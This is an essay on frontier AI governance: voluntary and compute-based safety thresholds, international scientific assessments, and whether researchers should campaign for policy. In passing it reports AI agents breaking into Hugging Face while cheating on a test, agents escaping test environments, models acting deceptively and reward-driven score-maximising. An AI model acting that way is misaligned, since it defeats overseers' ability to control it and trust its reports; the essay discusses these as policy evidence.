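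Critics consider the change a broken promise. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thanks the company for its honesty but argues that people relied on its commitments and that future promises, from Anthropic or its rivals, will now be worth less. In the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Oliver Habryka, who runs that website, writes that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy was binding. In his view, a company has not committed to pausing if it can change the commitment at any time.

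In the second version of its policy, Anthropic reserved the right to lower its safeguards if a rival passed a threshold without equivalent ones, provided Anthropic acknowledged the overall risk and pressed the U.S. government to regulate. Evan Hubinger, the Anthropic researcher who once insisted that the conditions for a pause were "very clear", now says he meant that the policy made the thresholds clear, not that Anthropic would never change them. He adds that the plan always depended on governments turning such policies into regulation.

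Habryka calls the old policy "obviously unworkable" and agrees that Anthropic was right to abandon it, though he thinks the company should be held accountable for having made the promise. Williams and Freund also came to prefer an honest retreat to a promise that Anthropic would not keep. But they argue that if the problem is that no company can realistically stop alone, Anthropic should campaign harder for rules that bind everyone.

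The episode is strong evidence against relying on voluntary triggers when the response is expensive. It is much weaker evidence against legal triggers, because a law could also make a company's rivals stop, at least within one country.

### Compute as a trigger

Several laws cover models based on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train them. Developers can estimate compute before training begins, but they can test for dangerous capabilities only once they have a model to test.

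California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed that most Claude models released that year were trained with fewer operations than that, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026).

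The law's total is cumulative and includes the operations used for fine-tuning and later modifications, according to La Nación's *Artificial Intelligence Act*. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) notes that Kaplan's colleague Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, clarified that Kaplan's figure also includes the later stages of training. If Kaplan had counted only the first stage, the models might still have exceeded the threshold. Since he counted the later stages too, most of the 2026 Claude models probably fall outside California's definition.

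The law probably still covers Anthropic. A company becomes a frontier developer when it trains, or starts to train, a single model above the threshold, and a commenter replying to backslashN points out that the largest Claude models may well exceed it. Anthropic would then have to publish a safety framework, but not a transparency report on each smaller model. The gap is more serious for a company that trains only very efficient models, because it could build a highly capable one without ever coming under the law.

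McCandlish concludes that a training compute threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOPs can miss capable models, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, a Chinese news report. Since June 2026, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> for large developers. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because the company believes it trains models more efficiently.

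A lower threshold has the drawback of covering many more models. The EU's AI Act already uses 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, and Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, estimated that between 103 and 306 models would exceed it by the end of 2028. Epoch AI warns that regulators will have to raise their thresholds over time or cope with a large number of models.

Regulators have reasons both to raise the compute threshold and to lower it, and no single number can address both for long. Developers can afford more compute each year, so more ordinary models exceed a fixed threshold. Meanwhile, better training methods let capable models stay below it. If the compute needed for a given capability fell to a third of its previous level each year, a capability that first took 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations would take about 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> two years later.

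*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommends using compute only as a first filter. The developer of a model above the threshold would have to notify the regulator, and the model would then undergo closer tests to determine which safeguards it needed. Kaplan's disclosure supports the 2024 academics' complaint that nobody had solid evidence for the thresholds in use, but it is a weaker argument against a filter than against a rule that imposes heavy duties based on compute alone. A regulator can set a filter's threshold low if crossing it requires only a notification at first.

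### Pretraining loss as an alternative

In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed a different measure: pretraining loss, which is how badly a model predicts text during the first stage of training. He suggested that companies agree on a limit to how far they will lower this loss until they can monitor and understand their models well enough, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

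Kaplan replied that loss is a poor guide to what a finished model can do. The figures he gave for OpenAI's models, reported in IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, support this well. The capability score is an index Anthropic uses internally.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

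A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scores higher. The difference comes from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model is rewarded for succeeding at tasks. Kaplan warns that a limit on pretraining would push developers to rely more on this stage, and that badly designed rewards can train a model to maximise its score instead of doing what its developers want.

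Pachocki's proposal is stronger than the table suggests, because he was also worried about monitoring. Kaplan concedes that models with more capable pretraining can do more of their reasoning without writing it down for people to read. Loss might therefore help in judging how hard a model will be to oversee, even if it is a poor measure of capability. Kaplan would combine several measurements, including capability tests on finished models, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and evidence of how much AI is speeding up research. He would also have companies admit resident outside auditors and wait before using a new frontier model to develop its successor. A combination of measurements is harder to game than a single number, but it leaves more to the judgement of whoever weighs the results.

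### Who sets the threshold and who judges it

Much of the trouble with vague thresholds comes from not deciding in advance what to do when tests are inconclusive. Anthropic treated doubt as enough reason to switch on its biological safeguards, but it judged that Opus 4.6 had not crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold even though it found that possibility hard to rule out. A commitment could state whether doubt is enough to trigger action. Doubt is a reasonable trigger for a minor measure such as a filter, while a pause needs stronger evidence.

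Thresholds also tend to seem less alarming once models reach them. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* asks what commitments people would have written in 2020, when they might well have called for a pause if an AI system behaved deceptively or pretended to share its developers' aims. Models have since done or nearly done such things, and the essay argues that companies should now honour the commitments they would have made. Such a list is easy to write with hindsight, and people may have learned since 2020 that some of these behaviours are less dangerous than they sounded. But a company can say this about any threshold it reaches, and a commitment offers little protection if saying this is enough to end it.

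Developers also judge their own compliance with their thresholds. FutureSearch notes that Google DeepMind's report on its Gemini 4 Argon model lists both of the company's thresholds for automated AI research as not reached. Readers largely have to take the company's word for this. Williams and Freund write that Anthropic will be "grading its own homework" under version 3.0, which requires outside review of Risk Reports only in narrow circumstances. Anthropic has since given its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, the power to request such reviews and approve the reviewers.

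California may go further. In September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom asked state agencies how to require outside evaluators at AI companies and independent checks of their safety frameworks, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). In November he released recommendations that the state set baseline standards and require independent testing during training, development and deployment, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). The state could also order an emergency shutdown and limit the use of AI to design its successors.

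These changes would stop developers from being the only judges of their own models, but the state would face the same measurement problems as Anthropic. It would also have to revise its thresholds as models and tests changed. A legislature could allow such revisions but make thresholds harder to abandon by requiring the regulator to publish its reasons for any change and forbidding it to loosen a threshold while a model that may have crossed it is under review.

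## The case for researchers who inform but do not campaign

Regulators who set a threshold, or decide whether a model has crossed it, need researchers to tell them what the test results mean. Some people think researchers should do this but leave the choice of policy to politicians. On this view, researchers may explain what a policy would probably achieve, but should not campaign for it.

Suppose an uplift study finds that novices with AI complete 15% of the steps in a harmless laboratory task, while novices with only the internet complete 5%. Three legislators who believe the study could still favour different policies. One may want licences for frontier models, another may prefer screening orders for synthetic DNA, and a third may accept the extra risk because the same models help hospitals. They disagree about how much risk to accept and who should pay to reduce it. Voters can remove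 legislators who make these choices badly, but they cannot remove researchers.

If a researcher also campaigns for AI licences, opponents of licences may wonder whether she chose a task for her study that would help her side. They can then reject her finding along with her policy. Campaigning also gives people a reason to leave out their doubts. A government planning its cyber defences needs to know that experts cannot yet tell whether AI will help attackers or defenders more, but campaigners on either side might not mention this because it doesn't help their case.

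### How the International AI Safety Report works

After the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, the UK government commissioned Bengio to lead the *International AI Safety Report*. More than 30 people wrote the 2026 edition, including Stephen Casper, who wants governments to make developers document dangers now, and Rishi Bommasani and Sayash Kapoor, who want strong evidence before governments restrict AI. Narayanan was a senior adviser. People who disagree about how much evidence regulation requires could therefore work on one description of the evidence, though they would have found it much harder to write a bill together.

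Outside specialists comment on early drafts. A fuller draft then goes to the senior advisers, to civil society groups, to companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and to an Expert Advisory Panel. More than 30 governments and international organisations nominate the panel's members, who give technical feedback. Bengio and colleagues say that the writers had full discretion over the content.

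The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) sets out the rules for the first edition. The chair has the final say over the scope, the choice of writers and the wording. If the advisory panel cannot agree on a point, the chair decides, and members who still object may have their views noted in a footnote or an appendix. The writers must also describe disagreements among experts in the wider field. The 2026 edition, for example, reports that some economists expect new jobs to make up for those lost to AI, while others think widespread automation could greatly reduce employment and wages.

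The rules allow sources that have not been peer reviewed, because the field moves too fast to wait for peer review. According to *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025), the writers select sources for originality, impact, and openness about methods, earlier work, limitations and opposing views. This leaves much more to the writers' judgement than GRADE leaves to a medical reviewer.

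The International AI Safety Report is not allowed to make policy recommendations. China, India, the United Kingdom and Saudi Arabia all nominated advisers for the 2026 edition, and they would be unlikely to agree on how to regulate AI. If the report had recommended licences, governments that oppose them would have had a reason to attack its evidence. Stephen Clare, one of the two lead writers, said policymakers should try to understand the situation better "regardless of where you stand on various policy questions", China Daily reported.

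### The UN panel

The General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in 2025 and appointed its 40 members to three-year terms in February 2026. They serve in a personal capacity. Bengio co-chairs the panel with Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize. Its job is to assess existing research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of non-military AI each year, in a way that is "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive".

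Governments discuss policy in a separate forum, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva in July 2026. Finlay (2026), in *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few*, describes a division of labour in which the panel builds the evidence and the Dialogue turns it into direction for policymakers. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) write in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* that the co-chairs declined to recommend policies because they thought recommendations would politicise the panel's evidence.

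The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) published its first assessment in July, after three months of work. Its members found that AI is improving faster than people can measure or govern it, and that nobody has a reliable way to keep control of highly autonomous systems. They also found that a few companies and countries dominate development. The United States has about 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has 15%, while private companies produced 91% of notable models in 2025.

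The benefits depend heavily on local conditions. In India, AI has helped screen more than 600,000 people for an eye disease caused by diabetes. The screening saved thousands from blindness, but only because an existing network of clinics could treat them. As for harms, the panel links chatbots that flatter their users to severe mental health crises, some fatal.

The members also list questions they cannot answer with confidence, such as whether AI's productivity gains on individual tasks will lead to faster economic growth and how much AI raises the risk of a deliberately caused pandemic. They have little evidence about whether existing governance measures work. Campaigners for or against regulation would have little reason to publicise this lack of evidence.

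In September 2026 three members warned against apocalyptic language, according to The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against ‘apocalyptic’ rhetoric on risks*. A reporter had asked them about a claim by Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic employee, that AI developers believed the technology "could kill us all by the end of the ...". Joelle Barral said that "investing in fear is not that helpful". Ressa complained that people treated AI risk either as certain extinction or as nothing much, and said the debate was turning into ideology. Bengio, who has often warned the public about AI himself, saw little use in shouting about the risks, because "someone else can also shout very loudly". He asked people to separate what scientists know from what they can only "plausibly" extrapolate.

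Barral is an executive at Google DeepMind, which has an interest in a calmer public. But Bengio's distinction is useful whoever makes it, and researchers can draw it without playing down a danger. A researcher can say that AI agents have broken out of a test environment, that she thinks more capable agents might escape control permanently, and that other experts disagree with the second claim.

### A proposal for NeurIPS

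Bommasani argued in 2025 that AI policy had plenty of people producing evidence and at least one good synthesis of it, but no process for helping researchers reach agreement. He proposed that NeurIPS, the leading AI research conference, provide one. More than 16,000 people attended it in 2024, and he thinks researchers and governments would take its conclusions seriously.

His model is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which the UN established in 1988. Its authors meet repeatedly to argue a question through instead of voting on it. If they still disagree, they describe their uncertainty in standard terms tied to numerical likelihoods. NeurIPS could start smaller, with a year-round working group, a special track for papers that analyse disagreements, and debates accompanied by surveys of researchers.

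Bommasani would begin with questions that depend mainly on technical expertise. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to evaluate them with tools "reflecting the state of the art", but researchers have not agreed on which tools those are. Some researchers also support compute thresholds, while others reject them as a poor proxy for risk or would use them only alongside other measures.

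He expects two main objections. Some researchers will say that a scientific conference should stay out of policy, and he replies that NeurIPS already accepts policy papers. Others will say the field is too divided. He answers that climate scientists also disagreed vehemently at first, and that people who disagree about a danger can still agree on how to measure it. The first *International AI Safety Report* found broad agreement that governments should judge open models by their marginal risk, although experts disagreed about how large that risk was.

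NeurIPS would be a good place to settle whether a test measures what it is meant to. It is less suited to choosing a threshold, which depends partly on how many harmless models a government is willing to burden. Many attendees know far more about neural networks than about pathogens or the cost of complying with a law. The conference also depends heavily on money from the AI industry, though Bommasani thinks conflict-of-interest rules can manage this. The surveys may be the most valuable part of the plan, because they would show how divided researchers are without pushing them to agree.

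### Choosing which risks to study

Experts who make no recommendations still choose what to write about, and that choice affects which problems governments notice. When Bengio and colleagues narrowed their report to emerging risks, they consulted widely and explained why. But someone who lost a job offer to a biased recruitment tool could fairly see the narrower scope as a judgement about whose problems matter most.

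The UN panel covers far more subjects, and critics want to know how it ranked them. Jason Tucker, Virginia Dignum and three colleagues do not doubt the members' integrity, but they write in Tech Policy Press' *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* that readers cannot tell whether a topic is prominent because the panel judged it important or because of who happened to be on the panel. They also think the members dwell on the failings of governance and undervalue rules already in force, such as the EU's AI Act and China's binding rules on algorithms.

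Such rankings are political as well as scientific. For example, no experiment could settle the disagreement that Tanner and colleagues report from consultations before the Geneva meeting, in which governments put building their own capacity first and most other groups put safety first.

Defenders of neutral assessment can accept all this and still ask experts to be open about their choices. The panel could publish the criteria it used and the topics it rejected. Several bodies with different remits would also help, since one can cover what another leaves out. But Bommasani points out that parallel efforts to form a consensus can fragment a field.

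### Advocacy in a neutral tone

Experts can also recommend policies without calling them recommendations. Members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI write that the arrival of AI agents "demands action" and that companies need legal incentives to develop safer systems. They say the most urgent change in governance is to regulate the systems that spread persuasive content as well as the content itself. They also call a UN-based platform a promising place for developers, governments and scientists to talk, although the panel is itself a UN body. This may be good advice, but the panel had promised not to prescribe policy. A critic could call it what Pielke calls stealth issue advocacy.

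Public statements about the assessment went further. In a press release from the United Nations (2026), Ressa said that the risks "are too high", and Secretary-General António Guterres urged leaders to act "without delay". Calling for action is part of Guterres's job as a political leader, but Ressa was speaking as co-chair. Research may show how likely a harm is, but calling a risk too high also requires a view about how much risk is acceptable. The National wrote in *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026) that the report had "urged governments" to strengthen international cooperation.

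The panel could avoid much of this problem by making its advice conditional. For example, it could say that if governments want to hold someone responsible when an AI agent causes harm, incident reports will have to record who controlled the agent. Governments would then choose the aim, and critics could check whether the measure would achieve it. Some value judgements would remain, but they would be easier to see. Open campaigners still have one advantage here, because readers can tell that their demands are not a neutral summary.

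### Reaching agreement in a fast field

The IPCC takes six to seven years to complete an assessment, according to Tony Oweke's *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. An AI assessment that took that long would describe models no longer in use. Even a yearly report dates quickly. Bengio and colleagues relied on evidence published before December 2025, so a government trying to understand loss of control after the Hugging Face incident in July needed something newer.

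The UN panel can issue short thematic briefs between its annual reports. Oweke warns that these briefs receive less scientific scrutiny, so governments get the information sooner but have less reason to rely on it.

Requiring agreement can also remove the most alarming possibilities from a report. According to The National, Ressa told reporters that the panel included only findings with broad scientific consensus. Bommasani notes that critics have accused the IPCC of focusing on outcomes that its authors could agree on and quantify, and so of playing down extreme ones. Experts on AI disagree most about extreme risks. A government might therefore read a cautious report as evidence that the danger is small, when the writers meant only that they could not agree.

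The best remedy is to report the disagreement. Bengio and colleagues give loss of control its own section and report that experts disagree about whether it is plausible. The UN panel's disclaimer says that no member has to endorse every point, but it doesn't identify who objected to what. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's proposal for such a panel, *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025), provided for notes of dissent. Printing such notes would let the panel include a serious possibility without pretending that everyone accepted it.

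### Whether governments use the reports

Governments can easily ignore a report that asks nothing of them. Oweke, who used to represent 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, thinks scientists lose credibility if governments interfere too much but become irrelevant if they are completely cut off from governments. The main scientific bodies have dealt with this differently:

| Body | What governments do | How it handles disagreement | Time between main reports |
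|---|---|---|---|
| IPCC | Nominate experts, help set the scope and approve the summary line by line; scientists can veto changes | Standard terms for uncertainty; dissenting comments | Six to seven years |
| *International AI Safety Report* | Nominate advisers, who comment on drafts | The chair decides; advisers may record dissent | About a year |
| UN panel | Appoint members through the General Assembly | Broad consensus; members need not endorse every point | A year |

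A government that has approved every line of an IPCC summary cannot easily disown it later. The AI bodies gave up this advantage in return for speed and independence. When governments negotiated the UN panel, developing countries wanted a larger role in guiding it and nominating its experts, but richer countries opposed any means for governments to influence it.

There is little evidence so far of the two reports' effect on policy. Advisers to the *International AI Safety Report* are supposed to promote its findings in their own countries, and Australia's industry department has published a summary of the 2026 edition on its website. The two reports may also have influenced what governments discuss. At a private meeting of policy experts in July 2026, some participants told Tanner and colleagues that the UN panel's work had widened the UN's agenda from building capacity to include safety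 and security. Others found the Geneva discussions abstract and saw no clear path forward. None of this shows that a government changed a law because of either report.

The United States is the hardest case for the claim that neutrality earns trust. The first *International AI Safety Report* was prepared for the Paris summit of February 2025, where Vice President J. D. Vance said, "I'm not here this morning to talk about AI safety". Bengio confirmed that the U.S. government commented on drafts of the 2026 edition but declined to endorse the final version. Its reasons are unclear. It was leaving other international bodies at the time, so it may have objected to taking part in an international effort more than to the science. Still, the report lost the support of the country where most leading models are made, even though it made no policy recommendations.

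Supporters of neutral advice can point to the IPCC, which also avoids prescribing policy. Bommasani says its reports are closely tied to the Kyoto Protocol and the Paris Agreement, the main international deals on climate change. This is good evidence that such advice can eventually influence policy. But governments adopted the Paris Agreement 27 years after the IPCC began, and researchers who expect AI to automate its own development within a few years do not think there is that much time.

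## The case for researchers who campaign

Researchers who expect serious danger within a few years have a reason to do more than write reports. Many of them think that people who see a danger first have a duty to say what should be done. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, compares AI to a bridge. In his view, experts disagree about whether AI has a 2–20% or a 90% chance of destroying civilisation, and a city would close a bridge at once if its engineers disagreed like that about the risk of collapse. An engineer who gave the city those numbers but refused to say whether to close the bridge would be failing at her job. But the comparison makes the decision about AI look easier than it is, because closing a bridge costs relatively little and engineers can point to the cracks.

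The duty seems strongest for employees of AI companies, who work with models that nobody outside has seen. Even David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump who opposes most AI regulation, conceded this gap in a September 2026 post to the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI: "I don't see what you see in the lab" (quoted in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff*, 2026).

Evidence also does not lead to laws on its own. *The Center for AI Policy Has Shut Down* (2025) cites an estimate that the average congressional staffer has 20 to 30 minutes a year to think about AI. Its author, Tristan Williams, worked for the center, which lobbied Congress for strict safety laws. Even familiar measures can stall. In *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* (2026), Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who runs the French think tank CeSIA, writes that the U.S. government's AI Action Plan mentioned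 screening orders for synthetic DNA, but no law yet requires it.

Companies, meanwhile, meet officials often. Of the 97 meetings on AI that senior European Commission officials held in 2023, 84 were with industry, 12 with civil society and one with academics, according to a count Segerie cites. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* (2026), by lgonza and a co-author, reports that industry outnumbered everyone else by 8.7 to 1 in ministerial meetings on AI at Britain's technology department. They point out that meeting companies is part of a minister's job. But if researchers stay away, ministers will hear about AI mainly from the companies that sell it.

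Researchers campaign by speaking for themselves, by signing joint statements, and by working with organisations that lobby full-time.

### Scientists who speak for themselves

Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI. Paul Christiano, who helped pioneer training AI from human feedback, told a Toronto audience in November 2026 that he saw a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, according to Forbes Australia. Legislators who believe this forecast still have to decide which policy to adopt in response.

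Bengio assesses research on AI risks and also campaigns for policy, including by supporting SB 1047. He campaigns outside the *International AI Safety Report* and the UN panel, so readers can use their findings without accepting his politics. Sceptics still have some reason for concern, since he has the final say over the report's wording.

Some campaigners think Bengio's neutral work is too cautious. When Bengio announced an update to the report in October 2025, Connor Leahy, who also warns about superintelligence, complained that it left out existential risk and loss of control. Segerie sees this as an example of experts censoring themselves. A more charitable explanation is that an assessment meant for people who disagree has to be cautious. The complaint also doesn't fit the full February 2026 edition well, since that edition has a section on loss of control.

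### From a pause to preparation

Joint statements show that scientists share a worry, but they can include only what all the signatories accept. The pause letter of March 2023 called for a specific policy, which no laboratory adopted. Two months later, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that proposed no policy, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed it.

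| Statement | What the signatories wanted |
|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | A pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4 |
| Statement on extinction, May 2023 | For the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority, like pandemics and nuclear war |
| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | A ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it is safe and the public strongly supports it |
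| "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 | U.S. support for an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI research |

"Pacing the Frontier", published on 28 July 2026, came entirely from employees of AI companies. A copy of the list saved that day (akrolsmir, 2026) contains 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) noted that there were 1,324 by 2 August.

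The signatories say the leading companies believe they may be close to automating AI research. They argue that nobody can predict how much this would speed up progress, but there is a real risk that AI will improve faster than people can understand or control it, so society may need to buy time. In their view, no company or country wants to slow down alone, and nobody yet has the technical and governance tools to coordinate a slowdown. They asked the U.S. government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

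The signatories did not ask anyone to slow down yet. In *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026), Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said that many of the signatories he had talked to did not want a pause but wanted the option of one. This position resembles the case for triggers, except that the signatories named no finding that should set off a slowdown.

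### The evidence behind the statement

The signatories cited no studies in the statement. The best evidence for their first claim came from Anthropic, which had disclosed in June that Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's internal code, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face break-in a week before the statement. Both facts are worrying, but neither shows that automated research is about to run out of control. A model can write most of a company's code while people still decide which experiments to run, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face were trying to cheat on a test rather than improve themselves.

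The signatures are a different kind of evidence, because they show what some well-informed people believe. They don't show a "strong consensus" in the industry, as the head of an AI watchdog group told Nolan. In Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Andrew Trask divides the early signatures by the number of employees each company has on LinkedIn. By this measure, about 9.8% of Anthropic's staff had signed, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. Many people who agreed may not have signed, and the employee totals probably include many who do no research, but almost half the signatures came from one company.

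The identities of the signatories are more impressive than their number. Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed. So did Dawn Song, a Meta vice president who co-wrote the Science article on evidence-based policy, and Dean Ball of OpenAI, who has argued that acting too early may lock in bad regulation. Ball wrote that he did not know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary, but that it would be negligent not to plan for one.

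The signatories agreed on less than one might expect from their number. Micah Carroll of OpenAI wrote that the world might urgently need an internationally coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban, while a colleague who also signed opposed stopping. Soares complained that "emerging risks" could mean either models that break into other companies or machines that replace humanity. Mowshowitz agrees that the wording is ambiguous but thinks this was the right choice, because it let people with different fears sign. However, the ambiguity also means that a legislator cannot tell from the statement how grave a danger the signatories have in mind.

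### What followed

OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement almost immediately. On 4 September, the lead legislators behind the California, New York and Illinois safety laws published a letter urging the leading laboratories to work together to slow development until safety research caught up (New York State Assembly, 2026). Amodei called for a slowdown that month, and Altman agreed.

Trump said the only AI regulation the country needed was a "strong and smart president", according to Hindustan Times' *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI*. Several of his senior aides had been pressing for more scrutiny of AI, but a plan for an industry-funded regulator stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk raised objections with the president. Mediafax's *Liderii din domeniul tehnologiei solicită reglementarea inteligenței artificiale*, a Romanian version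 of an Associated Press report, had listed Musk among the technology leaders calling for more government oversight.

The statement probably made it easier for politicians and company heads to talk about slowing down, but nobody can separate its effect from that of the break-in a week earlier. Wiblin, who wants a slowdown, thinks the Hugging Face hacks and Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic did the most to build support in Congress. If he is right, events mattered most, although Coxon's resignation mattered partly because Coxon spoke out.

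### Mixed motives

Sacks accused the companies of seeking "regulatory capture", or shaping rules to suit themselves. He told Amodei and Altman that they were the frontier and could slow down without anyone's permission. He also doubted that their motives were purely altruistic, because a company could face enormous liability if its model enabled a damaging cyberattack, and because customers prefer predictable models.

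The signatories' reply depends on the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose each of two companies values the outcome at 3 if both slow down, 1 if both race, 4 if it races alone and 0 if it slows down alone. Whatever its rival does, each company does better by racing, so both race and get 1 instead of 3. If a government fined any company that raced by the equivalent of 2, each would do better by slowing down. A company can therefore sincerely want a rule that makes both slow down, even if it would not slow down alone.

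Sacks's challenge is strong if Anthropic and OpenAI are as far ahead as he thinks, because two companies with a widening lead could slow down with little fear of being overtaken. But U.S. companies and policymakers do worry about being overtaken, and Axios reports that Chinese open models are catching up. The two companies might also break antitrust law by agreeing to slow down together. A signatory from OpenAI raised this problem himself, while Sacks says that suspending the law would let them form a cartel.

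Some of the suspicion is fair. Altman said OpenAI had helped word the statement, so it was not simply a protest by staff. But OpenAI paused its own model training after the Hugging Face break-in, so at least one company was willing to bear some of the burden itself. Opponents have interests too. According to the Hindustan Times, White House officials privately looked into whether Sacks, whose venture capital firm owns stakes in many AI start-ups, could profit from blocking regulation.

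These interests are a good reason to ask for the evidence the signatories left out. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI, who signed, wants companies to be required to publish more about how fast their research is moving.

### Research or advocacy

Jason Green-Lowe, who ran CAIP, made the most detailed argument for shifting money from research to campaigning in a 2025 series of essays, *An Activist View of AI Governance*. He estimated from job titles that U.S. AI governance had the equivalent of about 200 full-time researchers and 56 full-time advocates. He thinks advocates should outnumber researchers, because most people should work on the most important task, which in his view is changing companies' incentives. He argues that a chief executive who releases a model too early gets much of the profit and bears little of the harm.

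In *Shift Resources to Advocacy Now* (2025), Green-Lowe answers people who want to wait until they know which policies would help. He argues that researchers already know enough to be sure that the right amount of regulation is not zero. He would require developers to get a second opinion, for instance from an auditor, an insurer or a regulator, before they deploy a billion-dollar model.

This is a reasonable argument for some regulation, but it does not show how many researchers the field needs. A drug company employs far more scientists than people who apply for licences, although it can sell nothing without a licence. An auditor also can't work out which tests to run just from knowing that a second opinion would help. But research is worth less if nobody explains it to legislators, and 56 advocates is a small number for a country with 535 members of Congress and 50 state legislatures.

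Readers of Green-Lowe's essay raised other doubts. One wrote that advocates had worked with the Biden administration and that its order on AI had turned Republicans against a fairly neutral cause. Green-Lowe agreed that seeking an order from one party had been careless, and advised campaigners to back only bills with sponsors from both parties. Another reader expected investment to move to countries with lighter rules. A third thought companies would adopt technical solutions if these were cheap enough, and considered this more promising than trying to out-lobby a very rich industry. Green-Lowe wanted to take resources from governance research and had no objection to technical research.

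CAIP's record is hard to judge. Its staff held 406 meetings with congressional staffers in two years, and three offices accepted edits to draft bills, but none of the bills passed. Williams says "we don't really know" what difference this made. CAIP closed in 2025 after running out of money. Williams blames funders for demanding too much of advocacy groups and estimates that less than 3% of AI safety funding goes to advocacy, but also accepts that CAIP hired too quickly and that two members of its founding team left early. Funders feared that clumsy campaigning could make AI safety a partisan issue or lock in a bad law, but they had not given up on advocacy. *AI policy 501(c)(4) recommendations for individual donors* notes that Americans for Responsible Innovation, another advocacy group, had received large grants from Open Philanthropy, one of the field's biggest funders.

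Segerie revived the argument in 2026 and would like at least as many advocates as researchers. He admits a conflict of interest, since his think tank does this kind of work. One of his statistics shows why campaigners need researchers to check their claims. He wrote that only one of 1,534 written submissions to the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance mentioned "takeover". A reader who searched for the idea instead of the word found that 108 submissions, or 7%, raised loss of control or something similar. Segerie added the correction, though he still finds that fewer than 1% describe a threat to humanity's existence.

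### Briefing British lawmakers

ControlAI, a nonprofit that wants to prohibit the development of superintelligence, has published unusually detailed accounts of its lobbying. In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, Leticia García Martínez describes her meetings with members of the UK Parliament and the devolved legislatures between late 2024 and May 2025. About 80–85% of the lawmakers were only somewhat familiar with AI, and few had staff with time to study it. One in three agreed to support the campaign publicly.

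García Martínez found that lawmakers doubted her when she told them herself that AI could cause human extinction, so she showed them the 2023 statement and let them read the names. When someone suggested that chief executives were exaggerating the danger to attract investors, she pointed out that scientists such as Hinton and Bengio had signed too, and that some employees had risked losing millions of dollars in shares to speak out. Her answer about motives is persuasive, but a list of names shows only that experts are worried, and a lawmaker who sees only the list may not realise that other experts disagree.

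By May 2026, ControlAI had 125 supporters after 16 months, 93 in Westminster and 32 in the devolved legislatures, according to lgonza and a co-author. The campaign had only about three full-time staff, and nearly half of the lawmakers they met who did not already support it later signed. The two writers compare ControlAI with eight other British campaigns and rank it at or near the top for speed. Zero Hour, a climate campaign, took about five and a half years to win the support of 246 parliamentarians.

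The two assessors disclose that they belong to a group that some ControlAI staff founded, and ControlAI commented on their draft. The comparison is also less favourable to ControlAI when it counts only elected MPs. About half of ControlAI's 93 Westminster supporters sit in the unelected House of Lords, which leaves around 46 MPs in 16 months. The People's Pledge, which campaigned for a referendum on EU membership, won the support of 87 MPs in about 12 months. But it had well-connected leaders and a popular cause, while ControlAI started with no contacts and an unfamiliar cause.

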